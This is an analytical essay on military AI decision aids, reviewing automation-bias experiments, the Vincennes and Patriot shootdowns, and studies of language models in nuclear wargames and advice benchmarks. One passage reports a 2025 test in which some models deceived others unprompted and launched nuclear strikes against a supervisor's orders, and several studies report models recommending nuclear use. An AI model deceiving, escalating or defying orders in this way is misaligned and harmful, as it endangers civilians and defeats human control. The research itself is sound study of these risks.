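In Horowitz and Kahn's study, respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to follow an algorithm. In the study's statistical model, the people least familiar with AI switched 19% of the time, those in the middle up to 29%, and the most familiar 22%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But the estimate for the most familiar is based on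 few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

People switched only about two percentage points more often when the algorithm was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still being tested. Making the task harder had about twice that effect. People who had done well during practice were less willing to switch.

Switching answers isn't the same as automation bias, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer on good advice. But Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether each piece of advice was correct. The adviser was therefore right about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Such advice would disagree with a person's first answer in about half the rounds. If people switched only when it disagreed, they followed this uninformative advice in nearly half of the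 disagreements.

Their behaviour was understandable. On average, they had got only 53% of the practice pictures right, and they couldn't learn how often the adviser was wrong because nobody told them and they got no feedback after each round. Some did better by looking at the picture again. Horowitz and Kahn counted how often people corrected a mistake on good advice and how often they abandoned a right answer on bad advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, corrections made up about half of these changes for those with the least background in AI, but nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowing something about AI may therefore help people choose which advice to follow, as well as how much of it.

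### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, where Samotin works. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used the five easier rounds, in which people could check the algorithm's advice against the picture.

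The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The 516 and 1,592 rounds include those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. This difference is statistically significant.

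It is hard to say why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who can do a task themselves have less reason to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a language model. Kahn and colleagues argue that the timing matters little because the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. They suggest that military education helped the cadets, but say they can't prove it. Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it didn't predict who followed wrong advice after the adjustments.

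The cadets were also more sensitive to claims about testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-placed trust, which it would be in real life. But a headquarters could make the same mistake as the cadets if it trusted a supplier's promise of rigorous testing without seeing the results.

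Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, with both groups rejecting correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is doubtful because the total seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the person's first answer, although they say they counted only rounds in which it contradicted that answer. The 702 people did five easier rounds each, and an algorithm advised in about 45% of them, which gives roughly 1,580 rounds, almost exactly the 1,592 in the comparison. Someone who was right, saw the algorithm agree and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The finding that the cadets followed wrong advice less is more reliable, because they were probably right at first more often, which gave wrong advice more chances to mislead them.

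Mistakes in either experiment could not kill anyone, and the cadets earned a small amount of course credit for taking part. Just under half of those invited took part. They were students of about 22 or 23, and majors and colonels with twenty years' service may respond quite differently. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice.

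Surveys of attitudes provide a little more evidence. Kahn and colleagues summarise work by Paul Lushenko, who has surveyed American cadets and run an experiment on trust in AI within the US military. The people he studied trusted AI in theory, but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This is encouraging, but people who favour careful oversight in a questionnaire may still approve a label within seconds when many more are waiting.

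We should also be careful about extending any of these results to other aids. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another. A person who doubts a label on an aircraft can look again at the wing, but a commander who reads a language model's account of a rival's intentions has no picture to check. She may find it harder to notice that the advice is wrong, but she may also be more suspicious of it from the start. We can't learn from aircraft identification which effect is stronger.

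### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. Many writers cite the case as a warning against ignoring machines. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this identification.

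The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support that account. It includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who points out that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this was left to human judgment. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

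Aegis had correct data that should have raised doubts. It recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a Mode III transponder code. Airliners use Mode III, but military aircraft can too, so the code didn't show which kind of aircraft it was. The investigators concluded that if the captain had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired.

The crew went wrong partly by trusting another reading. One operator briefly saw a Mode II code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. To question an aircraft's transponder, he had to move a marker by hand as the aircraft moved. He had left the marker near the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft were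 known to send both codes. He had a sailor check the airline schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight. The room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late.

The belief then spread by word of mouth. In the last minute or so, another operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The captain's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a screen in front of him but did not look at it. He testified that he had reacted to colleagues he considered reliable. The large displays the captain used could not show altitude as it changed.

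The crew gave too much weight to a fleeting signal on one display and too little to steady readings on another. Nobody decided that Aegis was unreliable, and most of the crew's misplaced confidence was in each other. Their error was therefore not simply automation bias or algorithm aversion.

It is also unclear whether less confidence would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought that unlikely. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact flying straight at a ship in a gun battle and not answering its warnings. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he learned of the aircraft, and he had already let it come closer than the distance at which he first meant to shoot.

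The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, is a partial comparison. Two of its crew recalled judging the aircraft to be an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims, and its captain judged it no threat. But the aircraft was not heading for his ship, so he risked less by treating it as harmless.

### The Patriots

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system tracks objects in the air and helps its crew tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to failures in these automated functions. In their account, an error in the aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and the crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made matters worse.

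More trust in the screen might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, whose radar data were right, but the crews in 2003 needed to trust theirs less. Telling officers to trust machines more, or less, therefore can't prevent both kinds of accident. Officers need a quick way to check a label against information that doesn't depend on it. On the Vincennes, a display showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending could have provided that check, and Crowe recommended considering one.

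The Patriot accidents also show why training individuals may not be enough. If an army's procedures require crews to leave the system on its automatic settings, a soldier who does so may not be biased. Kahn and colleagues make this point about decision aids in general, and would place the responsibility on the senior officers who wrote the procedures. An experiment with individual volunteers can't measure this kind of overreliance. The experiment would have to include the orders, the crew and the fear of being the one who let a missile through.

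### From certainty to force

The two aircraft experiments show that machines influence people's answers, and that some of this influence is harmful. But neither experiment asked people how sure they were, so the results don't show how the advice affected their certainty. Somebody who follows an algorithm's advice may be convinced by it, or may be guessing and think the algorithm's guess is as good as her own.

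Research on language models gives direct evidence that machine advice can raise people's confidence beyond its accuracy, and that the wording affects how far. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how often language models' answers were correct when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the added length did not make the answers more accurate. People judged the answers' accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence. But the participants were answering general questions, not choosing targets, so the result may not hold for advice shown as a yellow box on a map.

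Overconfidence doesn't necessarily lead an officer to use more force. If an aid makes her too sure that a building is a school, she will be less likely to bomb it. A commander who feels certain may order a strike he would have ordered anyway. To link aids with the use of force, a study would have to show that they change what people do.

In a 2006 study that did not test decision aids, Dominic Johnson and colleagues found that more overconfident players of a wargame were more likely to attack. The players acted as leaders of rival countries and said beforehand how well they expected to do. They were overconfident on average, and men were more overconfident and more likely to attack than women. The researchers measured the players' confidence but did not alter it, so something else, such as a taste for risk, may have caused both the high expectations and the attacks. If so, an aid that raised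 a cautious player's confidence might not make her attack.

There is also evidence that numerical estimates make people more cautious, although many officials avoid them, partly for fear that a precise figure will make a guess sound like a fact and encourage rash decisions. In 2017 Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this by giving national security professionals descriptions of risky operations, with the chances stated either in numbers or in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information. An aid that displays "60%" may therefore make a commander more careful than an analyst who says "probably" would. The benefit would be smaller, or might disappear, if the aid always displayed 95%.

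Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also found that when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorest forecasters. This is a problem for proposals that every officer record her judgments as probabilities. Friedman's later experiment with a two-minute briefing suggests that training can remove some of the added overconfidence. Until officers are trained, a staff could show commanders its numbers only after correcting them for each forecaster's past accuracy.

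### An experiment that withholds the outcomes

One experiment could test all three claims and show how much late feedback matters. It should use serving officers of several ranks in small teams. Staffs make most of these decisions together, and one confident member can sway the others, as happened on the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues also recommend studying older officers and teams.

The teams would examine simulated buildings and vehicles whose true identity the researchers knew. For each one, every officer would privately state a probability that it was a lawful military target. Some teams would then receive an aid's advice, while others would look again without advice, since a second look alone may make people surer. Every officer would then state a second probability, and the team would choose to strike, hold fire or wait for another picture, knowing that a real target might escape while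 they waited.

The researchers would compare the second probabilities of officers with and without the aid to see whether it makes them more certain, then check those probabilities against how often the officers were right to see whether it makes them too certain. Suppose officers without the aid are 70% certain on average and right 65% of the time, while officers with it are 88% certain and right 75% of the time. The aid has made them more accurate, but the gap between their certainty and their accuracy has grown from 5 points to 13.

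To test the effect on force, the researchers would have to change the officers' certainty without changing the evidence. They could show two groups the same pictures and labels, but give one group well-calibrated probabilities and the other inflated ones. If the second group ordered more strikes, the inflated confidence would be the cause. They should also count how many of the additional strikes hit civilians, and include cases in which the aid wrongly labels a target harmless, since overconfidence there would lead to too little force.

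The teams would also differ in when they learned what each target really was, with some finding out immediately, some three weeks later, and some never. The researchers would record how often officers opened the original picture before accepting a label. If missing feedback increases automation bias, the teams that never learned the truth should open the picture less often as the weeks pass, and the decline should be faster with a very accurate aid. Cases in which the aid failed to flag a real launcher would reveal errors of omission, which the earlier experiments could not.

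Such a study would need to be large. Suppose an inflated display raised the share of cases in which teams chose to strike from 30% to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the study would need nearly 1,400 independent decisions from each of the two groups. One team could make dozens of decisions, but these would resemble one another, so the study would need more than that. An army that holds regular exercises could collect enough decisions over a year or two.

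Officers in the experiment would still know that nobody could die. Fear, noise and exhaustion affected how the crew of the Vincennes read their screens. Researchers can reproduce these conditions only in part, by setting short deadlines, adding a second emergency and having a colleague shout. Fear could make officers rely more on an aid or ignore it, so even a clear result from the experiment might not hold in a real battle.

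## Whether the aids push crises toward escalation

The officers in such an experiment would decide about one target at a time. In a crisis between states, the other government responds to each decision, and its response may give the first government a reason to escalate. An aid could therefore contribute to a war even if each of its recommendations looked reasonable at the time.

### How an aid could make a crisis worse or calmer

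A faster aid can make escalation more or less likely. Suppose a staff needs three hours to work out what a rival's fleet is doing, and an aid does the same work in ten minutes. The officers gain nearly three hours to check the answer if ministers still meet at noon, but nobody checks it if ministers meet as soon as it arrives. Maven saved its users hours of work before the strike in Minab, but nobody used that time to find out that the site was a school.

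People who expect aids to calm crises think governments will make good use of the time the aids save. Better information could also help, because a leader who can see that a rival's bombers are still in their hangars can wait. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, add that language models can take in more material than people can and let planners run many more simulations. But they point out that leaders in a crisis often need to imagine the opponent's position, or to slow events down until tempers cool. An aid designed for speed may not help leaders do either.

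A false warning from a decision aid can make a crisis worse, because a government that mobilises in response will alarm its rival. An aid might also recommend force too often, or list threats among the options so regularly that leaders come to see making them as ordinary.

Two sides' aids could also react to each other. Suppose one side raises the readiness of its forces by 10 points. The other side's aid recommends a response 80% as large, and the first side's aid then recommends 80% of that. If this continues, the steps shrink (10, 8, 6.4) and add up to about 50 points across the two sides. But if each aid recommends a response 10% larger than the step it detects, the steps grow (10, 11, 12.1) until somebody intervenes. Each aid may do well in its own country's tests, since matching a rival's move with a small margin looks like ordinary caution. The danger comes from how the two aids interact,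 which neither country can test without the other's software. Staffs working by hand can produce the same spiral, but they do so more slowly, which gives diplomats more chances to interrupt it.

### The Soviet search for signs of attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security service, the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then ran a programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to watch for signs that NATO was about to strike. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence.

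Moscow asked its London officers to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours. It also asked them to look for a blood drive and a rise in the price paid to donors, although British donors were not paid. Windows might be lit at midnight because cleaners were working or because officials were planning a war.

The KGB needed to know how many windows were lit in an ordinary week, and how many would be lit before an attack, to judge how useful the windows were as evidence. Its officers could have found the first number by counting for a year, but nobody could have known the second because NATO had never launched a nuclear attack.

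According to Gordievsky, many of the officers in London did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence. Modern software could collect such signs much faster and more thoroughly, but it would have no better way to determine what they meant.

The KGB also used a computer model, according to a review that American intelligence advisers wrote for the President in 1990. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items into one figure for Soviet strength as a share of American strength. By 1984 this figure had fallen to 45%, while the KGB thought 60% would be safe. Nobody could check whether the figure was right or whether the danger began below 60%, though a percentage may have looked more solid than a count of windows.

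Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack in November 1983, when NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. This makes it hard to say how much RYaN added to the danger.

### The first wargames with language models

Researchers have tested language models in wargames because they can't wait for a real nuclear crisis to see what the models would recommend. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) started much of the current debate. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries, each with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues ran each of five models ten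 times from each of three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at first, and some began arms races. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons, suddenly and without a reliable pattern. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and was the only model without further training on people's ratings of its answers. Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. One nuclear action therefore offsets 30 peace talks, so a few extreme runs can dominate an average score.

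These models are now mainly of historical interest, but later ones still give cause for concern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of twelve newer models. Some took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's orders. These problems persisted in models with more capable reasoning.

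Rivera and colleagues thought that people in similar games tend to be more cautious, but their study had no human players. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared the experts' choices with those of language models simulating teams of players. The game had no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises the result as models being "significantly more aggressive" than people. Lamparth and colleagues were more cautious, writing that models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario significantly affected those responses.

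### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known of the recent wargames. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all.

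On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. At the nuclear levels, an accident sometimes pushed the chosen action one to three steps higher, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

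Payne's paper gives 95% for two different results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning threats, alerts or demonstrations, in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached a level that he labels "tactical use" in 20 of the 21. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signalling in its headline, but quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets.

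The label is too broad, however, because it covers everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two steps that are only threats against the enemy's homeland. Payne notes three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these cases came from three different games and nobody in them used a nuclear weapon later, only 17 of the 21 games (81%) involved actual use. Accidents may also account for some of the strikes. The safest conclusion is that nearly all the games involved nuclear threats from both sides, and that most, perhaps nearly all, involved nuclear use.

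All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to that level. No model picked any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 escalated and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the "tactical use" level in one of six games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, which also differed. In one scenario with a deadline, the briefing stated that the side striking first would probably survive and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Still, a staff that tested an aid on questions without time pressure would have little reason to expect the same advice in an emergency.

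The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and enough territory won the game. Threats to attack the enemy's cities had their full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a losing side had a reason to use one. The models did not see the numbers attached to the actions, but they saw the results of earlier turns. A real government can sometimes gain from restraint, for example by keeping its allies or giving an opponent a way out, but Payne's rules made this much harder.

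### Asking models for advice

Other researchers ask a model a single question about what to do. This takes much less time than a wargame, so they can vary the question thousands of times. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios and turned them into more than 66,000 questions by changing which countries were involved. A typical question about escalation offered a forceful option, a peaceful one and sometimes a threat or show of force in between.

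Jensen and colleagues tested seven models and found that Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The researchers stress that they had no correct answers to compare these recommendations with.

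The same group then tested eight newer models on nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers asked each model every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, but each recommended actual use in less than 2%. These rates are far lower than a reader of Payne's results might expect, though a single answer is hard to compare with a whole game in which each side had many chances to cross the nuclear threshold.

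The models' inconsistency may worry a staff more than their average recommendation. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would therefore not know whether asking again would produce a different kind of advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

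The advice again varied greatly with the country receiving it. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This is compatible with the group's earlier finding that models recommended more escalation to the United States than to China and Russia. The earlier scenarios dealt mostly with conventional force, and a country with strong conventional forces has less need of nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues accept that some differences between countries may be good strategy, and they don't call them biases.

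In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a much starker choice. The models advised an invented country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the contest at once with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. In one version, Alpha was already far ahead and would win without launching.

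Even in that version, GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended launching every time in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the English prompt but told Sonnet to reason in English, the rate rose from 40% to 93%. With the same prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37%. Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The results therefore don't show that these models would recommend a launch to an official who asked them directly.

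### Why the models escalate

Payne explains the results mainly by differences between the models, because they behaved very differently under the same rules. He suggests that training on people's ratings of its answers made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. His suggestion about training fits the earlier wargame, in which GPT-4-Base, the model without such training, escalated most.

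In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) emphasise training text as a reason models may escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and far fewer writers have explained how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that rivals will believe their threats. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Rivera and colleagues had earlier offered a similar explanation, but neither group tested it.

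League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of how wargames are designed. The two researchers, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, ran a wargame in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided both war and demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

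League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, so chance could account for some of the difference. The game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its free choice of moves, and they say they don't know which mattered. Their own runs suggest that the goals were the more likely cause, since the nuclear strikes came after they changed Red's goal. The runs also suggest that models can escalate without a menu that offers them nuclear strikes.

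None of these explanations is enough by itself. Touchent gave every model the same goal and the same menu of options, and launch rates still ranged from zero to 100%, so the choice of model matters. But GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently across the scenarios in Payne's games despite having the same training, so the game matters too. Touchent's Japanese results could reflect the influence of training text, because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims. They are only indirect evidence, though, since five of the nine models showed no such effect and nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data.

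How a government should respond depends partly on why an aid pushes toward escalation. If the cause is a particular model, the government can buy a different one. If the cause is the training text, a developer can add more writing on restraint. If the cause is the goals the aid is given, replacing the model may achieve little, because staff in a real crisis will often tell the aid to find a way to win.

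### Making a model more restrained

Elbaum and Panter tried two remedies that any user could apply without technical training. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's wargame ten times for each remedy, using one small model, Mistral-7B. They chose it as a hard test because its developers had done less than others to train it against harmful answers.

One remedy was to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Suppose a model at temperature 1 would choose talks 70% of the time, sanctions 25% and an attack 5%. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, so the model would choose talks 88% of the time, sanctions 11% and an attack about 0.5%. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, halving the temperature reduced the average escalation score by 38%, and lowering it almost to zero reduced the score by 48%.

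The other remedy was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57%. Telling it to balance its aims against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%, while adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. The de-escalation instruction also reduced the number of nuclear actions across ten simulations from about six to none, although one or two runs may have produced all six.

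Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They do show that a model's tendency to escalate in such games can change. But lowering the temperature only makes a model more predictable. If its most likely answer is an attack, a temperature near zero will make it recommend an attack almost every time. Wording can also increase or reduce escalation. Fifty words made Mistral-7B more restrained, while Touchent's instruction to reason in English made Claude Sonnet far more willing to launch. A hurried officer could accidentally word a prompt in a way that has a similar effect.

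Their game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Some countries may have become more peaceful by giving up things their governments would have wanted to defend.

### What repetition cannot supply

Researchers can run a wargame between models hundreds of times in a few hours, which human players cannot do. But as with simulated battle plans, more runs reduce the statistical error without correcting the rules. If the rules reward escalation more than a real crisis would, every run has the same bias. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher with his thumb on the scale, who can weigh a steak a hundred times and get a precise but wrong weight.

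To find the distortion, researchers need to compare a model's play with something outside the game. League and Dawson suggest mathematically optimal play, historical crises and human players, all of which have drawbacks. In Touchent's contest, the optimal move is to destroy a defenceless country, so a model that played perfectly would give monstrous advice. Historical crises test a model's memory as well as its judgment. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Human players are the most useful comparison, but they too know that nobody will die. Panda and Reddie add that we can learn about models from games between them, but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war.

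Even a perfectly realistic game would not show how much escalation was right. In October 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba. He chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. No record can show what the bombing would have led to, or whether a milder response would have worked as well. Scoring an aid raises the same problem, because an aid that always recommended accepting a rival's demands would get an excellent escalation score but might encourage the rival to demand more.

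The statement that a model "tends to escalate" can therefore mean that it chose more force as the game went on, that it chose more than human experts did, or that it chose more than was wise. The wargames give evidence that many models escalate as a game goes on, and Lamparth and colleagues give some evidence that models choose more force than experts do. Nobody has shown that models choose more force than is wise. A government still has good reason to be careful with a model that is more aggressive than experienced officials, because the officials' judgment is the best standard available.

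### From playing a state to advising a leader

In most of these wargames, the model's choice takes effect at once. An aid in a headquarters would give its recommendation to a leader, who might reject it, ask for other options or telephone the rival. The benchmarks and Touchent's contest come closer, because the model recommends an action to somebody else. But no human received the recommendation, so they don't show what a leader would have done with it.

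Suppose leaders would use force in 20 of 100 crises without an aid, and the aid recommends force in those 20 and in 20 more. If the leaders always follow the aid, they use force in 40. If they follow it in a quarter of the additional cases, they use force in 25. They might also be put off by an aggressive recommendation, reconsider their own plans and use force in fewer than 20. Tests of the aid alone measure only how often it recommends force, but its effect on the use of force depends just as much on how leaders respond.

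There is very little public evidence on that response. Jensen and colleagues mention earlier wargame research in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation, but their own benchmark did not include people. After the nuclear benchmark, they listed how people and models interact as a subject for future research, along with collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios.

Researchers could study whether aids push crises toward escalation by giving teams of experienced officials the same simulated crisis and randomly assigning each team a cautious aid, a forceful aid or none. If teams with the forceful aid used more force than the others, its advice would be the likely cause. The researchers should let the teams question the aid, because a leader who can ask for the case against a blockade may respond differently from one who sees only a ranked list of options. Some simulations should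 also put an aid on each side, since researchers can't observe an escalating spiral between two aids when a single team plays against fixed events.

### The experiment on goals and menus

League and Dawson propose a cheaper experiment to find out why models escalate. Using one version of one model and one scenario, they would vary whether the players set their own goals or receive them from the game, and whether they describe their moves freely or choose from a menu. A few hundred runs across the four combinations would be enough to start with.

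If nuclear use rose sharply whenever the game supplied a goal, with or without a menu, the goal would be the likely cause in that game. If it rose only when the game supplied both, the combination would be the cause. With 300 runs, about 150 with a supplied goal and 150 without, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points. That is enough to confirm a change as large as the one League and Dawson saw, but they could easily miss a smaller one.

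The experiment could not settle the dispute over training text because it used only one model, whose training was the same in every run. To test Panda and Reddie's explanation, a developer could train two copies of a model identically, except for adding a large collection of writing on restraint and ending wars to one copy's training text. League and Dawson plan to compare several models later, but these will differ in many ways besides their training text.

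The researchers would also need to choose the goals carefully, because a model might respond very differently to "resolve the dispute on your terms" than to "keep your territory without a war." If they tried only the first, they could mistake the effect of an aggressive goal for the effect of having any goal. Governments usually want both to protect their territory and to avoid a war, so an experiment on advice to real leaders should include goals that conflict.
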